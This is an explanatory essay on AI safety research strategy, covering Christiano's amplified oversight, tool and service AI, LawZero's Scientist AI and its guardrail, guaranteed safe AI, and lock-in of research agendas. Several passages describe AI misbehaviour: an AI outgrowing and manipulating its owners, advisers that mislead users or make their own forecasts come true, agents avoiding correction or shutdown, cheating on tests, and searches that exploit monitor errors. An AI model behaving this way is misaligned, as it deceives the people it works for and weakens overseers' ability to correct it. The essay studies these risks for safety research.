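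Some MIRI researchers thought that aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem is impossible to solve, and that if aligning prosaic AI really was infeasible, people needed to know, because they would then have to rely on agreements not to build such systems. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, they also had different ideas of success. MIRI wanted a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence, while Christiano only wanted the next generation of intelligences to be in at least as good a position as humans were when building them.

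His main example of the danger was an automated company whose AI learns by trial and error to maximise profit. At first the owners benefit, because they control the computers and the signal that rewards the AI. As the AI improves, it may become better than they are at business, lobbying and manipulation, and they may lose that control. They could limit what the AI does, but a competitor who imposed fewer limits would have an advantage.

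Christiano concluded that people needed a way to train powerful systems to do what people want rather than maximise something easy to measure. But someone has to judge the systems' actions. He imagines, in 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. The supervisor can approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything she doesn't understand and permanently give up much of what AI could do.

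Christiano's proposed solution was a form of amplified oversight. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the new model help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats. If it works, oversight improves as the models do.

Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected that training a system to do something usually produces a system that mostly does it, with odd exceptions. These exceptions could add up when many copies work together. If an answer depends on 100 steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time. If a check catches and corrects nine in ten of the errors, this rises to 90%. Both figures hold only if the errors are independent, which is unlikely for copies of one model.

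If the next kind of AI does not learn from examples or rewards, the training procedures will be wasted. But researchers would still need to work out how a weaker judge can assess stronger work for almost any AI more capable than people, including one that only gives advice.

### Tools and services

MIRI and Christiano were both preparing mainly for agents, systems that act in pursuit of a goal. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already questioned this focus in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), titled with MIRI's name at the time. His example of an alternative was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it.

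In Karnofsky's account, an agent calculates which action would most increase some quantity and then takes it. A "tool" does the same calculation, then shows a person the result, its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can leave out the acting. Karnofsky thought a tool would have no reason to deceive anyone, and might help so much with aligning agents that any theory developed beforehand would become unnecessary.

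He also put the chance of disaster under MIRI's plan above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked an argument that an agent was safe. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

Yudkowsky answered that "just make suggestions" is much harder to program than to say. The machine needs a way to choose what to tell the user. If it chooses statements that will turn out to be accurate, it may favour predictions that come true because it made them. For example, it could tell investors that a bank will fail, and be right because they withdraw their money. If it chooses statements that lead to good results, it may mislead the user to get them.

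He also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess program's reason for a move may be a search through billions of positions. A machine might propose a DNA sequence that makes a cancer drug, and biologists might be unable to confirm that it would work. The person who approves such a plan is in the same position as the supervisor of the particle accelerator.

Most software acts without a person's approval. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because waiting for a person would take too long. Yudkowsky expected most of the research to be the same for a tool as for an agent, since both need a model of the world and some way to represent what the user wants.

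In the comments, Karnofsky suggested running something like AIXI as a tool. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts using a huge collection of programs, and that nobody would know what their internal workings represented. Karnofsky replied that software developers often build good interfaces for complicated systems.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extends the idea from a single tool to a whole economy of them, describing advanced AI as a growing range of services, each with a limited task. A translation service, for example, takes in a text, produces a translation and stops. It might translate better by drawing on more knowledge of chemistry and history than any person has, without having any goals for the wider world.

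Drexler thought rapid progress did not require a single AI that improves itself. One AI service could suggest new AI designs, another could test them, and a third could monitor the results. Developers could still build agents for particular tasks, but he thought agents with broad goals of their own would add little.

He accepted that services would bring many risks, since they could empower malicious people or make dangerous agents easier to build. He also wanted more research on how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

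If companies build general agents anyway, safety arguments that depend on AI having no goals fail, but several of the precautions remain useful. Developers can still separate proposing an action from carrying it out, limit what each part of a system can reach, and have independent systems criticise each other's work. Drexler thought collusion between such systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt. AI control researchers use similar precautions for models they assume are hostile.

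### What language models changed

Language models were not quite what any of these people expected.

| Assumption | Who relied on it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Existing methods will go a long way without a new theory of intelligence | Christiano | Held |
| Trial and error will do most of the training | Christiano | Failed at first; models learned mainly by predicting text, and developers added more reinforcement learning later |
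| A formal theory of reasoning will help people design advanced AI | MIRI | Failed; companies built language models without one |
| Powerful AI will first arrive as services | Drexler | Held |
| Specialised systems will provide most services | Drexler | Mostly failed; one model can translate, write code and answer medical questions |
| People can see how the system reached its advice | Karnofsky | Mostly failed; models can write out reasons, but these may not be the real ones |
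| Users will often want AI to act without asking | Yudkowsky | Held |

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits Drexler with seeing before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. But four years after his report, Drexler wrote that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still saw little value in such agents but thought people would probably build them.

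Tools have proved especially easy to turn into agents. A language model only produces text, so in that sense it is the tool Karnofsky wanted. But a developer can write a short program that carries out the commands in the text and returns the results to the model. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments worked this way. Developers can still put a person between the suggestion and the action, as Karnofsky proposed, but this makes the system slower.

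Drexler continues to defend the alternative. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource that people can direct through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, although sympathetic to him, notes that he says little about some important questions, including when people would want agents anyway. This is a serious gap, because in 2012 Yudkowsky gave a plausible reason to want them: people are slow, and their time is expensive. Whether a safer design would work is a separate question from whether anyone can persuade companies to build it.

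Language models have also made one part of alignment look easier, namely getting an AI to understand what people want. Before ChatGPT, Christiano argued that an AI would need only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. Dewey found this persuasive, and today's models understand people far better than that. But a system can know what people want and still learn to do something else, so the remaining dispute is mostly about what reinforcement learning does to a model.

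Turner took this up in a later exchange under Christiano's 2016 essay. He argued that rewards act during training to strengthen whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, so the system does not necessarily try to get them. Drexler had made much the same distinction. Christiano agreed that a system could score highly without trying to, but objected that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would reliably produce a system that did what people wanted. More recently he has argued that models increasingly do aim for high scores.

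Current agents can often foresee that they will be corrected, and those with access to a computer may have ways to avoid it. It is much less clear whether they compare outcomes under a stable goal. Cheating on a test is weak evidence that they do, since a model may only have learned a habit that was rewarded in training. An agent whose goal ends with the task, as Drexler would want, has no reason to gather power for the following year, but it could still have a reason to avoid being switched off partway through a two-day task.

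Researchers don't need to know how a model works inside to test whether it compares outcomes under its original goal. They can give an agent a long task, announce halfway through that they will change its instructions, and leave it an easy way to avoid the change. If the agent is comparing outcomes under its original goal, it should avoid the change more often when it has more to lose and less often when avoiding the change has greater drawbacks. MIRI's work on corrigibility would then apply quite directly to trained models. If the agent's behaviour depends mainly on how closely the situation resembles its training, researchers will learn more by studying the training than by refining a theory of ideal agents.

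## Can a research agenda get a safer design built?

Some researchers would rather change the design of advanced AI than prepare for whichever design companies choose. They are trying to raise *q*, the previous section's term for the chance that companies build the system their work applies to. This safe-by-design research succeeds only if the design is safer and somebody with enough money builds it.

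The most developed recent example is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Bengio thinks that companies give language models goals that nobody chose, first by training them to imitate people, who have goals, and then by rewarding answers that people approve of. He calls the result "implicit agency". The core of Scientist AI is a system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true.

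### A predictor without goals

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns a probability of 0.05 that the statement is true. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next piece of text. If people often repeat a false claim, a model that predicts text well will often repeat it too.

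LawZero therefore wants to label the training data in a process it calls contextualization. Each record becomes either a fact, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a "communication act", which records who said what, where and when. For example, a communication act can accurately record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, even though that claim is false. Most ordinary text becomes communication acts.

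The predictor still has to learn about the facts behind the claims. Whenever a record shows somebody claiming X, training includes "X is true" as one possible explanation. Suppose 40 papers report that a drug lowers blood pressure. If the drug works, that one fact explains all 40 papers. If the same company paid for all of them, its influence may be a better explanation, and the predictor can infer this from who wrote what.

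LawZero wants to train a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior, because nobody can calculate it exactly. An exact calculation would give every possible account of how the world works a starting probability, higher for simpler accounts, and then adjust these probabilities according to how well each account explains the data. The predictor can be honest in this sense and still be wrong, for example because the data are poor, but its answers should not depend on what they will cause.

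Consequence invariance, the rule that training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, is meant to keep the predictor from making its own forecasts come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly. A system rewarded when its published forecasts come true could learn to do the same. LawZero would instead train on a fixed set of past records, and would not choose between versions of the predictor by how their forecasts turned out.

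This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection about self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose publishing a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of failing would frighten investors enough to make the chance 90%, while publishing a forecast of 5% would leave it at 5%. Either forecast would be accurate once published. Training doesn't favour either one, so separate code, called the scaffold, has to choose between them using rules that people can inspect.

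The scaffold also contains a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would increase the chance of a harm the designers have specified. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer.

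### The safety case

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail in place, would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the designers allow.

The focus is on harms that require many coordinated errors. For example, suppose a chatbot could seriously damage the mental health of 100 users only if its guardrail missed the danger at 100 points in each user's conversations, for a total of 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

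Bengio and colleagues group predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. Their main result is:

chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss before training starts, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

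The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the safety case depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small. Nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be small because only very particular combinations of errors would cause the harm, and *C* to be small because training contains no signal towards those combinations.

The chatbot calculation is a poor guide to *R* because errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million had a general blind spot for gradual manipulation, *R* would be at least about one in a million, even if the harm required 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues call their 1% figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also accept that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors with similar loss vary a lot.

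Consequence invariance doesn't rule out every kind of steering. In the paper's example, a number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the published forecast. A predictor that fully satisfied the condition couldn't steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because the condition treats up and down alike and the predictor would have to pull equally hard towards −5. But it could steer the number towards zero, because zero stays the same when up and down are swapped.

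Researchers can test several of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it might hold | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts will explain the data better than a list of who said what | One fact can explain claims in many places | Sample the predictor's explanations and compare its answers about a claim with its answers about who made it |
| The predictor will interpret factual statements as people intend | Each statement has to fit with its paraphrases, translations and related measurements | Change only the wording or language, and check for contradictions |
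| Dangerous predictors are rare among those with similar loss | Serious harm requires errors that fit together | Train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within a narrow range of loss |
| Training does not favour dangerous predictors | It never rewards consequences | Check whether information available during training, such as gradients, identifies predictors with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous property |

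A search that found many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The search is also difficult in practice, because *R* describes networks before training and a network with random weights almost never predicts well. Researchers therefore can't easily collect a sample of untrained networks with low loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest that methods from statistical physics might help.

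The argument also requires the starting probabilities and the data to be neutral, meaning nobody has rigged them to produce harmful predictions. And the guardrail has to work over a long period as well as for each answer. If each release raised the odds of harm by 1% and the effects compounded, 500 releases would multiply the odds by about 145.

Bengio and colleagues exclude several dangers from their safety case: deliberate misuse of the predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, attacks through malicious queries, interactions between several predictors, and agents built on top of a predictor. They say what contextualization has to achieve but don't provide a finished method for doing it. This is therefore a safety case for a type of system, and a company would have to do much more work to make one for an actual product.

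### Do agents bring the danger back?

Leaving out agents is the most serious of these omissions, because companies want to sell agents. Bengio told Wiblin in April 2026 that a predictor could be turned into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. He believes similar mathematics can provide similar guarantees for such an agent. In July, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) described such agents as a current research direction.

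Critics had raised the problem when Bengio and others first proposed Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One commenter on the paper's forum summary wrote that it is easy to make an agent by accident once an oracle's answers regularly affect the world. A system that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player if somebody always plays the move it rates highest.

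Another commenter replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause particular outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes, whereas an oracle's answers depend only on what is true, whatever people intend to do with them. This is a good reply if a person occasionally asks the oracle for advice, but it is much less convincing if a program asks about thousands of actions and carries out the best one, because the program is then selecting for outcomes itself.

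Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one in 10,000 harmful plans as safe. Someone who considers ten harmful plans will probably never come across such an error. A program that searches through 100,000 will find about ten that are wrongly rated safe, and may choose one that also scores well on the user's goal. This can happen even though nothing in the example has a hidden goal.

Bengio and colleagues nearly concede this point when they write that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve alignment by itself. They don't need one for their theorem, because they never train the predictor to satisfy the definition. But an agent that searches for plans the guardrail will accept does put the definition under that pressure.

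An agent built this way could still be safer than an ordinary one. Its goals would be in code that people can read, and its estimates of harm would come from a system not trained to please people. LawZero's *Research* page divides agency into intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and describes a plan to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. The agent would have all three, so its safety would depend on how well the explicit limits worked.

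A different objection is that the predictor might become an agent without anyone building one. In a discussion of the LessWrong post *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side argues that the model that best predicts the data is likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed reasoning is so general. The other side answers that developers normally make a predictor by fitting a model to past observations, rather than by asking an existing, boxed agent for forecasts. If goal-directed reasoning makes predictions more accurate, training could favour it without rewarding consequences, and *C* might not be small.

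### Guaranteed safe AI

Scientist AI relies on making one component honest. Another approach is to check an AI's proposals without trusting the AI. David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a family of such designs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Each has a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that defines what must not happen, and a verifier that uses the world model to check whether a proposal satisfies the specification.

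Suppose an AI controls the outlet of a 100-litre tank that now holds 60 litres. According to the world model, up to 5 litres flow in each minute. The safety specification is that the tank must never overflow. The AI proposes letting out 3 litres a minute for the next 15 minutes. At worst the tank gains 2 litres a minute and ends with 90 litres, so the verifier accepts the plan. It would reject the same plan for 25 minutes, because the tank might then need to hold 110 litres. The verifier can check the plan without any information about how the AI produced it.

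But if a storm sends in 10 litres a minute, the tank will overflow within six minutes, even though the proof contained no mistake. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. Both are easy to write for a tank but much harder for an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, because the world model would have to include people and the specification would have to define which effects on them count as harm. Scientist AI has a similar limitation, because its guardrail relies on the predictor's model of the world.

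Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI used in safety-critical settings should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that above some level of risk developers should have to show their systems are safe. They also think the approach could plausibly remain competitive with AI without guarantees. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI programme, led by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. By January 2026 Dalrymple was much less worried about ordinary language models, and if he is right, there is less need to replace them.

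### What it would take to change the design

Steven Byrnes gives three conditions for steering the field from one AI research programme to another. People must know which programme is safer, be able to argue for it in a way others can follow, and do so early enough.

DeepMind's move towards language models roughly met the last two conditions. But the design favoured on safety grounds also turned out to be more capable, so the case is weak evidence about whether a company would accept a safer design that was less capable.

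Scientist AI only partly meets the conditions. Critics still dispute whether it would be safer once people build agents with it. The argument for it is now public and unusually explicit about its assumptions, but an executive can't look up the values of *R* and *C*. Scientist AI is also late, since companies have already spent years and a lot of money on language models. Bengio said in April that LawZero needed to speed up its engineering over the next year or two. If AI starts to automate its own development in that time, the design may be ready only after the decisions it was meant to influence have been made.

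Bengio tries to make up for the late start by keeping the change small. Scientist AI can use most of the techniques and data companies already use, with a different training objective and data format. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor could in principle learn everything a language model learns about which word comes next, using the same data and computation. They haven't tested this. Except in experiments, they also don't want to start from an existing language model, so a company would have to pay for a new training run.

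Performance is the main uncertainty. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that the best way to do science is to seek out information, so a system that can't act will always lag behind those that can. It adds that observations alone often can't separate cause from effect. For instance, people who take a drug may be healthier because the drug works or because healthier people choose it, and an experiment is the usual way to find out. Bengio and colleagues answer that people or the scaffold can search, use tools and run experiments while the predictor remains passive. This is plausible, but much of the system's usefulness would then come from the part that the safety case leaves out.

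A commenter on the 2025 proposal pointed out that a less agentic design loses some of its safety advantage if it needs more computation to reach the same ability and more computation tends to make systems more agentic. Bengio expects the opposite for Scientist AI, because more computation should bring the predictor closer to the honest posterior. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

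Consequence invariance would also require a commercial sacrifice. Companies normally keep the version of a product that users like best, but LawZero's rules wouldn't let them choose between predictors this way. Their competitors could still use this method to improve their products.

Wiblin doubted that the design would be more capable, because if it were, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies under intense competition concentrate on small changes to the current recipe. He has since published it, so the first explanation will become less convincing if companies still show little interest. The competitive pressure is harder to overcome. Wiblin suggested that a leading company wouldn't want to move 20% of its staff to a project that might fail, but a company that was already losing might take the risk. Bengio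 found this plausible, but neither named a likely candidate.

LawZero can't pay for a full test itself. According to Wiblin's summary, it has raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hopes to reach hundreds of millions with government support, but a frontier-scale model would cost billions. A $2 billion model would cost about 57 times what LawZero has raised. Habryka's lowest estimate of total investment in AI in 2023, on his very broad definition, was more than 5,000 times what LawZero has raised. Bengio also said LawZero needs more computing power, which the leading companies already have.

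With so little money, the guardrail may be the most important part of the agenda. Companies already use AI to monitor their agents, and they could replace those monitors with an honest predictor without replacing the agents. If there is a 5% chance that companies adopt the whole design, and the work is useless otherwise, its expected value is 5% of the value of full adoption. If the guardrail still provides a fifth of that full value when companies reject the rest, the expected value rises to 24%.

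The guardrail's predictor would have to be capable enough to assess the agents it monitors. A small predictor might miss the danger in a plan from a much more capable agent, an honest mistake of the kind the safety case excludes. The guardrail could instead block every action the predictor is unsure about, but that might stop many harmless actions too. If an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful, and the predictor is unsure about 100 including that one, the company loses 99 harmless actions to stop one harmful one. A company in a close race would be tempted to relax the limit.

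Governments could reduce this temptation by applying the same limit to every company. Bengio wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI only with techniques that offer strong assurances of safety, such as Scientist AI. A working guardrail would help make that demand credible, much as Critch expected interpretability to do. Consequence invariance would be harder to enforce because, according to Bengio and colleagues, it is hard to confirm from a system's behaviour. Inspectors would probably need to see the training code and know how the company chose which version to release.

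## How can a specific plan commit a field to the wrong path?

A research field can get locked in to one approach, much as AI companies have with language models. A locked-in field keeps to its approach because switching has become difficult, whether or not that approach is the best one. Lock-in can result from a series of choices that each made sense at the time.

### What makes a path hard to leave

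People learn research from supervisors, who teach the methods they know. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) uses the QWERTY keyboard as an example of how training can keep a design in use. Christopher Sholes arranged the letters that way in 1873 to make his typewriter jam less often. Employers bought QWERTY machines, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it. By the time jamming stopped being a problem, typists were already trained on QWERTY. A rival keyboard from 1932, reportedly 35% faster, never caught on. A researcher who has spent five years learning to train and test language models has a similar reason to prefer problems that use those skills.

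Funders and reviewers often have to judge work quickly, which is easier when it resembles work they have seen before. Arthur's own working paper took six years and 14 rewrites to get into print because it challenged economic orthodoxy so strongly, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued it. Some of the rewrites may have improved it, but a safety researcher on a one-year grant can't wait six years for reviewers to get used to an idea.

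Benchmarks give reviewers a number to compare. A researcher whose method raises a model's score on a sycophancy test from 70% to 80% has a clear improvement to report, while someone who discovers that the test misses the worst kind of sycophancy has no score to show, though her result may matter more. Once many papers use a benchmark, newcomers also have to use it if they want readers to compare their results with earlier ones. AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' experiments may strengthen this effect, because they make it easy to search for higher scores.

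Tools can have much the same effect. Suppose the first experiment of some kind takes six months, mostly to write the software, and each later one takes a week. Once that software exists, a researcher with three months can do a dozen experiments of that kind but can't finish one that needs new software. She will probably choose the familiar kind even if a new one would teach her more.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

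*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) describes how such advantages can decide a contest between two technologies. People adopt one or the other in turn, and each technology improves as more people adopt it.

The same model can describe researchers choosing between two agendas. Half the newcomers are theorists, who value agenda A at 10 and agenda B at 6. The other half are experimenters, who value A at 6 and B at 10. Each person already working on an agenda adds 1 to its value, by writing tools, reviewing papers or giving advice. The newcomers arrive in random order and choose whichever agenda is worth more to them.

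At first theorists choose A and experimenters choose B. But if A's lead grows to more than four people, everyone chooses A from then on. With a lead of five, for example, A is worth 11 to an experimenter, 5 more than at first, while B is worth 10.

Until then, each newcomer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. It takes 25 newcomers on average for one agenda to get five ahead, and each agenda has an equal chance of getting there first. If the first two newcomers happen to be theorists, A's chance rises to 70%. None of these figures depends on which agenda would make AI safer.

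Better information helps a lot, even if far from perfect. If B is the better agenda and 60% of newcomers prefer it for that reason, A's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 12%.

Reversing the result afterwards is much harder. If A leads by 20, a funder who adds 10 to the value of B will not change anyone's choice, because A is still worth 6 more to an experimenter and 14 more to a theorist. If the funder adds 25, everyone chooses B, and if the payments continue, A will eventually lose its lead. Arthur saw the same problem for governments that subsidise the weaker of two options, such as road and rail, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one drives out the other option.

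Lock-in doesn't happen if an agenda stops gaining value from new people early enough. If only the first three people on an agenda add to its value, A can never gain more than 3 over B, which is not enough to attract an experimenter, so both agendas survive. If each person instead makes an agenda less attractive, perhaps because the easy results have gone, newcomers spread out and the two agendas stay similar in size.

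Safety research may still get locked in even if it has diminishing returns of this kind, as Cotton-Barratt assumed when he compared work on early and late AI. He was measuring the value of research to the world, but researchers also consider their careers. A crowded area can offer more jobs, readers and colleagues even while each extra person in it contributes less to safety. If so, people will keep joining it long after they would do more good elsewhere.

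Lock-in is less severe for research than for machinery because researchers can change agendas, whereas the adopters in Arthur's model choose once and never switch. But expectations may make lock-in worse, as Arthur pointed out. For example, a student who expects most safety jobs in five years to be in interpretability will train for it, and so help make the expectation come true.

Arthur's theory, as described on his Santa Fe Institute page, implies only that the winner "need not be the best". The model gives no reason to think the winner is usually worse.

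### Nuclear reactors

The best-known test of Arthur's theory is in nuclear power. Nearly all commercial reactors use ordinary "light" water, rather than heavy water or gas, to carry heat away from the fuel. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that light water dominated the market even though people considered it inferior to other technologies. He attributed this largely to the US Navy, which adopted light water early and developed it heavily for submarine reactors. Light water therefore had a large head start when electricity companies began to buy reactors.

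In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Like Cowan, the magazine attributes the choice of light-water reactors largely to non-technical causes.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) instead attributes the dominance of light water reactors to their performance. According to the study, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission built experimental and demonstration reactors of several kinds, and light water reactors proved the most economical and reliable. The commission concentrated on them only after the alternatives had failed in a second round of demonstration plants.

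Both accounts could be right. Suppose one design starts with a reliability score of 60 and gains 5 points with each plant built, while its rival starts at 70 and improves equally fast. After four plants the first design scores 80, which is 10 points above the rival's first plant, although with equal experience it would always be 10 points behind. A fair trial of the two reactors would favour the worse design. Neither the trials nor Cowan's argument can therefore settle whether the alternatives would have been better after the same amount of development, because nobody developed them that far.

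The reactor case fits the later part of Arthur's model better than the beginning, because the Navy's decision was neither small nor random. It may even have been a good decision for submarines. Arthur thought lock-in most often happens when people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, then build too much around it to switch easily when conditions change. RLHF could become a similar case if its success with chatbots leads companies to keep relying on it after AI systems become too capable for people to judge.

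There is stronger evidence that light-water reactors were hard to abandon than that choosing them was a mistake. US companies bought all of the country's commercial reactors between 1963 and 1975, so rival designs had only about twelve years to catch up. The US nuclear regulator then gained most of its experience with light-water reactors, which left it poorly equipped to judge the safety of other designs. In *Technology Assessment*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, officials and reactor designers described the cost and time of licensing and building a new design as an obstacle.

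Money alone did not end the lock-in to light-water reactors. The Department of Energy's nuclear office spent more than $2 billion on other kinds of reactor, but by 2017 none was close to being ready for use. According to Physics Today's *DOE Advanced Nuclear Reactor Program Deemed Ineffective*, a university and think-tank review that year criticised the office for overemphasising light-water reactors. The office also managed its research badly, so lock-in doesn't fully explain the failure.

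### The hardware lottery

Computing hardware can favour one line of research without anyone intending it to. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title to name cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The alternatives may look like failed ideas when they only lacked suitable hardware.

Neural networks caught on after suitable hardware happened to become available. They require many simple calculations that can run at the same time, as computer graphics does. In 2012 researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on graphics chips made largely for video games, and its success persuaded many others to take up deep learning. This gave researchers a reason to concentrate on networks that those chips could run, and chip companies a reason to improve the chips for them.

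*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that this can speed up research as well as misdirect it, because people concentrate on ideas they can test immediately. Its example is text diffusion, which produces text by refining a whole passage in steps. If chips suit transformers much better, companies may neglect text diffusion even if it would have been better in the long run. Hooker expected the problem to grow as chips became more specialised.

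Researchers have some power to change the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to produce them. But it adds that people usually develop new tools to suit the ideas they already hold. An AI safety group has much less influence over chip design than the companies that buy most of the chips.

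This matters for safe-by-design research because a safer system may also have to run efficiently on chips made for language models. Scientist AI has an advantage because it could use most of the same techniques as those models. A design that needed different hardware would have to persuade reluctant AI companies and chipmakers at the same time.

The hardware lottery is good evidence that tools affect which ideas get tested fairly, but we can't tell from it which of the neglected ideas should have succeeded.

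### Should AI safety have a single paradigm?

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi warned against settling on one paradigm too early. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for a scientific field's shared assumptions about its theories, which problems are interesting and what counts as solving them. Shimi saw the appeal of having a shared paradigm. In complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require, a reader can understand what a new result contributes without knowing who wrote it. In alignment, he usually guessed where a new post fitted from its author and a few keywords.

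He saw two ways to give alignment a single paradigm and disliked both. One was to study a basic concept, such as agency, until a solution became obvious. But the first paradigm in a science often can't answer the questions that later scientists consider fundamental, and replacing it can take decades. If advanced AI may arrive soon, the field can't rely on one concept for that long. The other was to fix what "AI" and "well-behaved" mean and make everyone work within those definitions. Researchers could then make steady progress, but they might be working on the wrong problem.

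Shimi preferred to let several paradigms coexist. Some researchers would study what kinds of AI people might build, others what good behaviour means, and a third group how to get AI to behave that way. The third group would state which answers to the first two questions it was assuming.

Commenters replied that hardly anyone was proposing what Shimi opposed, and he said he had heard the proposal only in private conversations. One commenter argued that Shimi was himself making the field more paradigmatic by giving everyone a shared way to organise their work, and Shimi mostly agreed. The commenter also asked what researchers should do differently, and thought they were already good at not becoming too attached to one approach. So the discussion is weak evidence that the field was about to settle on a single paradigm. Shimi's point about fixed definitions still holds for individual agendas,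 including those that assume advanced AI will be a language model.

A newcomer might commit to an agenda too early even if the field has several. Issa Rice describes the pressure to do this in *There is pressure to rush into a technical agenda*, a note on Rice's personal wiki, Issawiki. Rice thought that probably only one technical agenda would turn out to be useful. If Christiano was right, MIRI's work was probably useless, and vice versa. Yet Rice wrote that newcomers felt pressure to pick one because nearly everyone was already working on an agenda, technical research had more prestige, and there was no up-to-date guide to what people were unsure about. Well-known researchers occasionally argued about strategy in public, then went back to technical work.

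Rice presents this as personal experience and allows that other people may feel a different pressure. Still, this single account describes a way for lock-in to begin before anyone has learned a particular method. Rice responds that it is fine to spend about two years on strategic questions before choosing what to research.

Whether two years is too long depends on how soon the research is needed. Suppose a newcomer who chooses immediately has a 20% chance of picking a useful agenda, and two years of study would raise this to 50%. If she has ten years before the research is needed, studying first gives her four useful years on average instead of two. If she has only three years, studying first gives her 0.5 useful years instead of 0.6. With these numbers, studying first is worthwhile if she has more than about three years and four months.

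### Does the field choose easy problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment theorist John Wentworth argues that most AI safety researchers work on easy problems when they should work on those that could decide whether humanity survives. He compares them to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is there.

His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small but tangible results. These encourage him and show funders that he has produced something, so he carries on.

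This kind of selection can be very strong. Suppose 50 researchers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of the first group give up but only 10% of the second. After three years about three people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. The result is the same whether or not the easy problems are the right ones to work on, as Wentworth acknowledges.

He describes a similar selection at AI companies. A chief executive who wants to win the race to general intelligence talks to two safety thinkers. One believes that racing is incompatible with safety, and the other holds a view that can barely be reconciled with racing. The executive adopts the second view, and staff gradually make it even more favourable to racing.

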